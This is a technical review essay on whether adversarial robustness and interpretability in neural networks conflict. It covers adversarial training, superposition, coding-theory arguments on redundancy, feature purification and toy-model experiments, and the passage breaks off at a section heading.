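# Robustness and interpretability in neural networks: is there a tradeoff?

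## What robustness and interpretability mean here

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them by lowering the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Engineers would like networks to be robust, so that disturbances do not ruin the output, and interpretable, so that a person can find out how the network arrives at it. The evidence on whether these aims conflict is mixed. Image classifiers trained to resist hostile changes to their inputs often look easier to interpret than ordinary ones. But networks in which several components can do the same job are harder to analyze, because removing one component may change very little. The apparent contradiction arises partly because people use both "robustness" and "interpretability" for several different properties, and a result about one pair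 of properties need not hold for another.

### Hostile inputs, noise and damage

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that a network gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is how little a network's output changes under the worst small change to its input, within a stated limit. The usual way to get it is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as two nested problems:

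$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the parameters, L the loss and δ the change to the input. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change in the allowed set S that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The procedure computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back into S if it has gone outside, and repeats. Training then updates the parameters on the altered image. The result is called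 a robust model, to distinguish it from a standard model, which is trained in the ordinary way.

The allowed set usually contains every change whose size is at most ε. The ℓ∞ measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 measure is the square root of the summed squared changes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) scaled pixel values between 0 and 1 and used ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 for handwritten digits, 4/255 for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.005 for a subset of the larger ImageNet photographs. A limit of 0.3 is almost a third of the whole range, while 0.005 is little more than one brightness level out of 255. The word "robust" therefore means little without an ε and a measure of size. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) also noted in their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*,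 that resistance to one type of change does not guarantee resistance to another. Text has no pixels, so in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) perturbed the vectors into which a language model first converts each piece of a word, by up to a tenth of their average length.

Tolerance to random noise is a much weaker requirement than tolerance to adversarial changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure it by the probability that adding a random vector to the input changes the predicted label. Only very strong noise fools most networks, although a tiny adversarial change can fool them on virtually any image. This is because the boundary between two predicted classes is close to the image in a few directions and far away in most, and random noise rarely points in the directions where it is close. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input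 values, so for a linear classifier, a random change has to be roughly 55 times (about the square root of 3,072) as long as the worst-case change to move the image equally far towards the boundary.

Tolerance to component loss is how well a network keeps working when some of its neurons, layers or attention heads (units that move information between the words of a text) are missing or disturbed. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output, to see what changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the necessity of a set of components as the share of performance lost when those components are ablated. If a network scores 90 percent on a task, and 81 percent with one head ablated, the necessity of that head is 0.1.

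If a network tolerates the loss of components well, then every small set of its parts has low necessity. The better it survives ablations, the less a single ablation reveals. This limits ablation as a method, but doesn't by itself make the network harder to interpret. Two identical copies of a readable component could each have zero necessity and still be easy to understand when examined directly.

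Such copies are an extreme case of redundancy, where the same information or function is available from more than one part of the network. Dropout, a common training method, encourages redundancy by switching off a random share of the units at each training step, say 50 out of 100, so that the network has to produce its answer with the rest. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the inside of networks, says that dropout keeps neurons from adapting too closely to one another but increases redundancy.

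### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A monosemantic neuron has one meaning, which makes it easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates strongly at the word "blue" and hardly at all elsewhere, and manipulating it shifts the output towards or away from blue things. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so an observer cannot tell from its activation alone which of them was present.

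A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it need not have its own neuron. A layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and researchers usually look for features as directions in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate this with word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty were separate directions that can be added together. In symbols, the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on the current input. This is a working assumption, and Barez and colleagues cite substantial evidence that some representations do not fit it.

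In a distributed code, each feature is spread over many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. Each feature could have its own neuron, or we could rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, so that one neuron carries the sum of the two features and the other their difference (up to scale). Both neurons are then polysemantic, but no information is lost. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original code. However, losing a neuron from the rotated code harms both features, whereas losing one from the unrotated code destroys one feature and spares the other. To tolerate component loss, a network needs redundancy, and so more neurons than the features strictly require; spreading features out is not enough by itself.

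Another source of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, in which two features, each present (1) or absent (0), are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, and it fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature independently appears in 5 percent of inputs, that happens once in 400 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 95 percent of each feature's variance. A purely linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. Overlapping directions cause interference, a false signal that one feature produces in another, which is tolerable when features are rare. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the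 directions of five sufficiently rare features formed the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions.

Reading neurons one by one cannot separate features that overlap like this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Elimadi trained SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, which rewrite 768 numbers using an average of 32 entries out of 12,288. A researcher can label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. The entries are estimates of the network's features, and an SAE can score well even if its estimates are poor. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that came close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, although their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

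### Readable gradients, readable features and small circuits

An attribution is a score for how much an input, neuron, head or feature contributed to an output. For images, the simplest attribution is the input gradient, which gives each pixel a number. Researchers often display these numbers as a picture called a saliency map. If the map highlights the parts of the image a person would consider relevant, such as the outline of a dog, the gradient is perceptually aligned. In many papers on robust models, interpretability means perceptual alignment. A readable gradient shows which pixels matter, but not what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues add that attribution methods can give very different results for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's parameters.

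A neuron in a network, or a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the network's activations, is readable if a person can look at everything that activates it and find one description that fits. This inspection is slow, so researchers often use a measurement instead, such as how accurately an SAE of fixed size reconstructs the activations.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour of a network. A standard test case is indirect object identification: after "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", a language model should continue with "Anna". In Elimadi's analysis GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections that might take part. To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit of k connections reproduces alone, which is its faithfulness, Elimadi computes

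$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

where Y is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the corrupt run a version with the names swapped. The circuit run keeps the clean values on the k chosen connections and puts corrupt values on all others. If the clean run scores 3, the corrupt run −3 and the circuit 2.4, faithfulness is 5.4 divided by 6, or 90 percent. The fewer connections a circuit needs for a given faithfulness, the less there is for a person to inspect.

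These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of models. In Elimadi's experiment, the robust GPT-2 Small used 26 percent fewer SAE features on the name task than the standard one, but its circuit was larger, equal or smaller depending on the faithfulness required. Pairing each meaning of robustness with each meaning of interpretability gives nine questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

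| | Readable input gradients | Readable neurons or features | Small faithful circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial robustness** | Do the gradients of robust models highlight what people consider relevant? | Do robust models hold fewer features, with less overlap? | Do robust models need fewer connections for the same behaviour? |
| **Tolerance to random noise** | Does resistance to noise make gradients less noisy? | Does it spread features over more neurons? | Does it add parallel routes to the same output? |
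| **Tolerance to component loss** | Do spare parts alter which pixels matter? | Do spare parts hold clean copies of a feature, or fragments of many? | How many backups must a circuit include to be faithful? |

### What would count as a tradeoff

Robustness and interpretability trade off if, among networks of a given size and accuracy on a task, the highest achievable interpretability falls as the minimum required robustness rises. It cannot increase, because a stricter requirement only rules out networks. Claiming a tradeoff is stronger than claiming a correlation, since it means that no training method can avoid losing interpretability as robustness increases. If the highest achievable interpretability stays level instead, any conflict that engineers encounter comes from their current methods.

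Tsipras and colleagues proved a result of this strength for a different pair, adversarial robustness and accuracy. In their artificial task, the label is +1 or −1. One input value equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each of many other values is random noise centred on η times the label, where η is small, so each is only weakly related to the label. Averaging enough of these weak values predicts the label more than 99 percent of the time. But an adversary who can shift each value by up to 2η can make all the weak values look like those of the opposite class. Only the one strong value can then distinguish the altered inputs from genuine members of that class, so a classifier that is nearly always right about the genuine members will be wrong about most of the altered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy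 of at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so 99 percent ordinary accuracy allows at most 19 percent under attack. This bound holds for every classifier on that task, regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

Comparing a few trained networks cannot establish whether there is a tradeoff in general, and it can mislead if the networks differ in accuracy or size. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy, and a network may look simpler only because it does less. On a second task, in which the model must give an end year later than a given start year, Elimadi's robust model used fewer features but also performed worse, so Elimadi did not count the result as an independent matched comparison. Size matters because Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a significantly larger network than classifying ordinary images does. Backups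 also take up capacity. A larger network might therefore have both properties even if a tradeoff exists at a fixed size.

A correlation between robustness and interpretability may also arise because robust networks represent less of the input. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes toy models drop features that an adversary could exploit, and that the remaining features overlap less because there are fewer of them to store. The paper leaves open whether real networks become more interpretable in this way.

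### Early claims and later doubts

The idea that robustness and interpretability go together came from work on gradients. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues observed that the input gradients of robust image classifiers lined up with edges and other visible structure, while those of standard models looked like noise, though they described these experiments as only exploratory. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) presented readable gradients as a general property of highly robust networks, not only a side effect of adversarial training. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Noack, Ahern and colleagues reported the reverse effect, that networks trained to have interpretable gradients became more robust. These findings belong in the top left cell of the table, and the worry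 about redundancy belongs in the bottom row. That worry grew as researchers turned from gradients to internal components. *Toward Transparent AI* cites work linking robustness and interpretability in both directions, but also warns that language models may contain many attention heads that can be removed without much loss, and that some heads may not be worth interpreting. Later work added a concern about self-repair, in which the remaining components change their behaviour to compensate for an ablated one. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the reasons why locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour it produces.

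## Theoretical arguments for and against a tradeoff

Theory supports both sides. The main argument for a tradeoff comes from coding theory. A network that has to survive the loss of neurons benefits from spreading each feature over several of them, which makes single neurons harder to interpret. Two other arguments suggest that adversarial robustness and interpretability go together. Attackers can use overlap between features to change the output, so resisting attacks should reduce overlap. Adversarial training should also make networks ignore cues that people cannot see. All three arguments rest on assumptions that may not hold in real networks.

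### Redundancy and the capacity of a layer

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat a layer as a noisy communication channel. The noise is dropout, which independently sets each neuron's activation to zero with probability D. The capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits, that it can carry reliably.

Consider a single neuron first, and suppose it never uses the value zero to carry a message, so that a zero always means dropout has struck. (This costs almost no capacity if the neuron can take many different values.) With probability 1 − D the next layer receives the exact value, and no uncertainty about it remains. With probability D it receives a zero, which carries no information about the original value. The information that gets through is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains:

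$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-D\,H(X)=(1-D)\,H(X)$$

X is the value sent, Y the value received, and H(X) the entropy of X, the average number of bits needed to specify it. Dropout is at least as harmful as an erasure channel, which loses each symbol with probability D and marks where the loss occurred. An erasure channel's capacity is 1 − D times the noiseless capacity, so no code can get more than that fraction through dropout. The capacities of independent neurons add up, so a layer with noiseless capacity C can pass on about C(1 − D).

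The choice of code matters only when there are several such layers. Suppose every neuron carries its own piece of information and each layer copies the last. A piece survives N layers only if dropout never removes it, which has probability (1 − D)^N, so about C(1 − D)^N of the information is left. Alternatively, the first layer can encode slightly less than C(1 − D) of information redundantly, so that all of it can be reconstructed from the surviving neurons. The next layer reconstructs the missing values and writes out the full code again before dropout is next applied. Losses therefore don't accumulate, and about C(1 − D) gets through however deep the network is. With D = 0.2 and N = 5, the code without redundancy keeps 0.8⁵C, or about 0.33C, while the error-correcting code keeps about 0.80C. The two would be equal after one layer, but after twenty the code without redundancy would keep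 only about 1 percent of C.

These figures are limits for very wide layers. In a layer of 50 neurons, 20 percent dropout removes 10 on average but occasionally 18 or more, so a practical code needs a larger reserve. Training may also fail to find a good code even if one exists, although Marshall and Kirchner found that a very deep network trained to preserve its input under dropout avoided the exponential loss.

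Redundancy can make neurons harder to interpret because mixing features can protect them with fewer neurons than copying them. Suppose two features, a and b, must survive the loss of any one neuron. Storing two copies of each takes four neurons. Three are enough if they carry a, b and a + b, since any two of these values determine the third, but the a + b neuron is then polysemantic. In larger layers with 20 percent dropout, each feature needs three copies to bring the chance of losing it below 1 percent (0.2³ = 0.008). Copying then stores only one feature per three neurons, while an efficient code can approach 0.8 features per neuron. A network that is short of neurons therefore gains from mixing features, and Marshall and Kirchner conclude that moderate noise discourages monosemantic neurons.

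This conclusion is limited, because only some of the neurons have to be mixed. In the example, two of the three neurons still carry one feature each. Coding theorists call such a code systematic, and every linear code has a systematic version with the same capacity. A layer of 100 neurons could keep 80 features in 80 monosemantic neurons, fill the other 20 with well-chosen mixtures, and in principle recover from the loss of any 20. Coding theory thus requires only about a fifth of the neurons to be hard to read at this dropout rate. But it does not imply that training will produce this version rather than one in which all 100 neurons carry mixtures, so networks may well end up with the less readable one.

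Even then, the layer as a whole could remain readable. If three neurons carry a, b and a + b, their activations always lie on a plane, and a linear readout recovers either feature. Redundancy might even help, since a redundant layer uses only some of its available directions, and standard statistical methods can find those. Marshall and Kirchner leave this question open, but they argue that codes without redundancy can be very hard to decode. Their example is a network that takes a prime p, a base g and an exponent x, and outputs g^x mod p. If the final layer holds only this result, recovering x from it means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which they assume to be infeasible for suitable large p. But this shows only that the input is hard to recover. "The layer holds g^x mod p" would still be a short and complete description of the layer, and storing the result redundantly would not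 make x easier to find.

### Overlap between features as a way in for attackers

The interference argument concerns adversarial robustness and superposition. It starts from the same activation vector as before, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, but with every direction wᵢ of length 1. A network that reads a target feature t by projecting h onto wₜ obtains

$$w_t\cdot h=f_t+\sum_{i\neq t}c_i f_i,\qquad c_i=w_i\cdot w_t$$

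where cᵢ is the overlap between feature i and the target. The sum is the interference. On ordinary inputs few features are active, and their contributions partly cancel out. As Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out, the network can also learn a threshold below which it ignores small false signals. An attacker can get past both protections by changing many features at once, each in the direction that pushes the target the same way. If feature i changes by δᵢ, the reading of the target shifts by the sum of all the cᵢδᵢ.

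If the whole perturbation may have length at most ε, the attacker moves the target furthest by making the change to each feature, δᵢ, proportional to its overlap with the target, cᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift is then ε times the square root of the sum of the cᵢ². For example, suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target. Raising each by ε/10 gives a perturbation of length ε. Each feature contributes 0.1 × ε/10 = ε/100, so together they move the target by ε. A direct attack of the same length would move it equally far, but here the target feature has not changed. Combining the direct and indirect attacks within the same total length moves the target by about 1.41ε. A random perturbation of length ε, spread over the same 100 features, typically moves it by only 0.1ε, because most of the contributions cancel out. If ε limits the change to each feature separately,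 as the ℓ∞ measure does, the attacker can raise all 100 by ε and move the target by 10ε.

No arrangement of features lets a network in superposition avoid this. When n features share d dimensions, the average feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to at least n/d − 1. In 100 dimensions, this minimum is 1 for 200 features, the same as in the example, and 4 for 500 features, which makes the indirect attack about twice as powerful as the direct one.

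Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the corresponding result for classifiers. Let W be the matrix that turns inputs into activations, and let w_A and w_B be the directions that the network uses as evidence for classes A and B. The perturbation of a given length that best turns an A into a B is proportional to Wᵀ(w_B − w_A). The attack therefore also changes inputs unrelated to either class, in proportion to how closely their directions line up with w_B − w_A. If the directions for all the classes were at right angles to each other, the attack would change only the inputs that are evidence for A or B. In toy networks, projected gradient descent found attacks close to this optimum.

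Gorton and Lewis think of ordinary training as reducing average interference, and adversarial training as reducing worst-case interference. If networks can reduce worst-case interference only by giving up superposition, robust networks will represent fewer features, with less overlap, and those features will be easier for a person to separate. Gorton and Lewis therefore expect the goals of robustness and interpretability research to be closely aligned. However, robust networks would have less capacity, because superposition lets a network simulate a much larger one.

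However, the alignment would apply to features more than to neurons. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, because the attack depends only on the overlaps between features. But rotation can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones, as in the example with two features that share two neurons. Reducing interference therefore makes monosemantic neurons possible, but it doesn't make them likely, because it doesn't favor feature directions that match individual neurons.

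It is also unclear how much of the vulnerability of real networks interference explains. The calculation assumes that an attacker can change each feature separately and equally easily, but a real attacker changes pixels, and a given change in pixels may move some features much more than others. A shift that stays below the network's threshold has no effect. The arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number, because a feature may overlap with many others and still be robust if it doesn't affect the decision under attack. A network could therefore become more robust by moving its overlaps to where they do less harm, while remaining just as hard to interpret. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

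### Cues that people cannot see

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong input value and many weak ones, a linear classifier can be vulnerable to attack without superposition, since it has no hidden features that could overlap. Suppose the strong value is right 95 percent of the time and the weak values are informative enough when combined. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine (a common type of linear classifier) trained in the standard way then gets over 99 percent right on ordinary inputs and under 1 percent under attack. Adversarial training gives 95 percent on both, which a classifier can achieve by using the strong value alone. The robust classifier is then much easier to explain, because it has one relevant input instead of many, but it is less accurate on ordinary inputs.

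Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, generalise this distinction. For them a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, whether or not a network represents it. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

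$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition, usually because an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training does not discourage the use of such features, since they reduce the loss as well as any others.

To show that ordinary photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3 percent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent by chance. In a harder version, the wrong label depended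 on the true class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The features people can see then consistently pointed to the wrong class, but the network still got 43.7 percent right. In a third experiment, they built images that retained mainly the features used by a robust model. Standard training on these images produced a network with considerable adversarial robustness, even though the training included no adversarial attacks.

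Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a standard network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on non-robust features. If a researcher smooths a saliency map until it looks like a dog, for example, the map will leave out part of what the network used. Robust training could get around this by making the network rely less on cues that people can't see, so that a faithful explanation would include fewer of them.

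Ilyas and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why the gradients of robust models look better. They consider two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The gradient of the standard classifier points along Σ⁻¹μ, so it favours input values with little noise, even if the classes hardly differ in them. Suppose the first of two input values averages ±1 with variance 1, and the second ±0.1 with variance 0.01. Both are equally informative, as each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But the gradient is (1, 10), almost entirely in the second value, where a change of 0.2 is enough to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Robust training has the same effect as assuming more noise. It replaces Σ with

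$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the attack gets stronger. For λ = 4, the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31 and the gradient becomes (0.69, 0.33). Its angle to the line between the two class means falls from 79 to 20 degrees. The theorem itself covers only the worst case over all possible means, so it does not promise an improvement for every pair of classes. And the line between two class means is only a stand-in for what a person would find meaningful.

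The step from "robust" to "readable" is the weakest part of the feature-selection argument. Tsipras and colleagues reason that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that also has to ignore them will rely on features more like the ones people use. This requirement rules out some features that people cannot see, but it doesn't make the remaining ones meaningful. If most of the horse pictures in a dataset carry the same photographer's watermark, the watermark is a robust feature because small pixel changes do not hide it, but it has nothing to do with horses.

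Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features account for most attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in the ordinary sense, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial "bugs", which arise from blind spots in a particular set of weights and do not add or remove any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. If such bugs are common, much of the robustness gained from adversarial training may come from fixing blind spots, which would not remove any cue that people cannot see. Stevinson and colleagues have a more basic objection to the framework. They argue that robustness depends on the network as well as the feature, because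 the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

### Purifying neurons

Adversarial training might also improve features without discarding them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study inputs that are sums of a few features out of d possible ones, about k at a time, plus noise. The features have directions M₁, M₂, … at right angles to each other, and the label depends on a weighted sum of their strengths. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that when gradient descent trains a two-layer ReLU network on such data, many neurons end up with weights of roughly the form

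$$u\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}\pm M_i$$

leaving out constant factors. The neuron has learned one feature, Mⱼ, together with a faint trace of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

With 10,000 features, of which about 28 are active at a time, each trace has a weight of 0.0028. An ordinary input contains only a few features, with varying signs, so the mixture responds to it with about 0.0028 per unit of the input's length. A perturbation that contains a little of every feature, with matching signs, produces a response of 0.28 per unit of length, 100 times as large. The mixtures in different neurons point the same way, so their effects add up in the output. The network can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on almost all slightly perturbed ones. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no amount of additional training data would fix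 this.

The mixtures build up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights slightly in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the features is one such direction. Ordinary inputs barely activate the mixtures, so standard training does not remove them. Adversarial training uses inputs that do activate them, and this removes the mixtures while leaving the rest of the neuron nearly unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from 0 to over 42 percent, while the weights of most neurons kept nearly the same direction. Accuracy on ordinary images was over 80 percent before and over 65 percent afterwards.

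Purification is a more direct argument for readable neurons than the interference argument, because it leaves each neuron closer to a single feature. It also conflicts with the idea that robust training works by discarding non-robust features, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's account it neither removes old features nor adds new ones. But the theorem applies to a favourable case, in which the network has more neurons than features and so doesn't need superposition. The mixtures come from gradient descent and would appear even if the network had no overlapping features. A network with too few neurons might keep several strong features in each one, however well adversarial training removed the faint traces.

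Allen-Zhu and Li's model also provides an argument for a tradeoff. The simplest classifier for their data would be linear, the kind many people would consider easiest to interpret. Without noise, a linear classifier could classify the inputs correctly, but none can withstand perturbations much longer than 1/√d, which is 0.01 in the example. A classifier that first sets weak signals to zero can withstand perturbations approaching 1/√k, or about 0.19. Robustness thus requires a more complex function. In this case the extra complexity does little harm to interpretability, since each unit responds to a single feature, and only when its signal is strong enough. On other tasks the extra complexity might make the classifier harder to understand.

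### Random damage and worst-case inputs

The coding argument predicts that robust networks have less readable neurons, while the interference argument predicts that they have more separable features. Both predictions can be true, because dropout removes neurons at random, whereas an attacker uses knowledge of the network to choose an input. Error correction does not protect against such an input, because a redundant code carries a false signal created in one layer through the following layers as reliably as a true one.

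Worst-case inputs can require a much larger layer than random inputs. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) considers m features stored as random directions in d dimensions, with k of them active at a time. A layer of threshold units has to decide whether both features in each pair are active. If the active features are chosen at random, their interference mostly cancels out, leaving a typical interference of √(k/d) in any one reading. The largest interference across all readings is greater by a factor of about √(log m), so the layer needs dimensions in proportion to k log m to get every answer right. An adversary who knows the directions can select active features that all push one reading the same way. Their combined contribution then grows in proportion to k rather than √k, and the layer needs dimensions in proportion to k² log m. For 20 active features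 out of a million, ignoring constant factors, that is about 5,500 dimensions instead of 280. A layer between these two sizes would be right on nearly every random input but fail on some that an adversary could construct.

Li and colleagues distinguish reliability, which averages over random inputs, from robustness. They also show that a small, direct change to a reliable layer's activations can make an output wrong. With k active features, the activation vector has a length of about √k, or 10 for 100 features, and a change of length around 1 in the right direction is enough.

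A single layer could in principle satisfy both the coding and the interference arguments. Suppose it has 100 neurons and represents 60 features, whose directions are at right angles to each other and spread over all the neurons. The features don't overlap, so an attacker cannot use interference. With suitably chosen directions, any 60 surviving neurons determine all the features, so the next layer could recover from the loss of up to 40. Every neuron would be polysemantic, but a linear readout could still separate the features perfectly. However, the layer holds only 60 features, when superposition might let it hold several hundred. Resisting attacks and surviving damage both take up capacity that could otherwise represent more features, so at a fixed size either kind of robustness may conflict with capability before it conflicts with interpretability.

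## Experiments on toy models whose features are known

The interference argument is about overlaps between features, which nobody can measure exactly in a real network without a complete list of its features. Toy models avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the features, generates data from them, and trains a network small enough to examine completely. In these models, vulnerability to attack generally rises with superposition, and adversarial training reduces both. However, the experiments test interpretability only indirectly, by measuring superposition and assuming that features are easier for people to separate when they overlap less.

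### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the input x is simply a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses this list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and the model then tries to rebuild the original:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and b contains an adjustable bias for each feature, which the model adds to that feature's reading. A negative bias acts as a threshold, because the ReLU outputs zero for any reading too small to outweigh it. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x.

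The ReLU lets two rare features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. Without the ReLU, the model would gain nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The direction of a feature has a length of about 1 if the model represents the feature, and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore a rough count of the represented features, and dividing it by the number of dimensions m gives the usual measure of superposition:

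$$\text{features per dimension}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2$$

A model that represents 40 features in 20 dimensions scores 2, and any score above 1 means the model uses superposition. When Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, the score stayed at 2 over a wide range of sparsities, in which the features formed antipodal pairs, and then rose as the model moved to more crowded arrangements.

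### More overlap, more vulnerability

The toy model reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so an attack tries to make the reconstruction as wrong as possible. Elhage and colleagues limited the length of the perturbation to 10 percent of the average input length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, but when inputs are very sparse, most of the ReLUs output zero and pass no gradient. They then calculated the best attack on each output feature directly from the overlaps in WᵀW, and used the one that increased the error most. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without superposition, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

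Linear algebra gives a reason to expect such a relation. If n feature vectors of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, a perturbation of length ε can change the readings by a total length of up to ε × n/m. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, that is twice the length of the perturbation, before the biases and ReLUs remove part of the change.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity, ranging from features that are always present to features present in a tenth of inputs. Using the attack of Elhage and colleagues, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. But this attack targets a single output, so it may not cause the largest total error. For their main results, they instead added a little noise to the input and took one step along the gradient of the total error. Vulnerability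 again rose with superposition, except for a striking dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. They don't explain the dip, but it may occur because each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up many small contributions.

A correlation of 0.99 does not by itself show that superposition caused the vulnerability, because changing the sparsity also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should weaken the correlation, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so leave an attacker fewer ways to affect the output. That is plausible, but comparing models trained on the same data is a better check.

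### Adversarial training reduces the overlap

For this comparison, Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of models at the same sparsities, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary inputs and on attacked ones. At a given sparsity, the robust models represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the models whose overlaps Gorton and Lewis plotted, the average overlap between two different features was about twice as large after standard training as after adversarial training. (They also found indirect signs of reduced superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier.)

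Elhage and colleagues had already briefly tried adversarial training and found that it reduced superposition. But to eliminate it, they had to allow perturbations 80 percent as long as the input, which is a large change. With attacks of 10 percent, Gorton and Lewis likewise found fewer features but a very similar geometric arrangement.

Many of the robust models were also less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlaps are harder to exploit than others, so part of the robustness may come from rearranging overlaps rather than removing them. The extra robustness may also be partly an artifact, because they trained and tested the models with the same one-step attack, and a model can learn to resist such a weak attack without resisting stronger ones.

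### Which features the robust model drops

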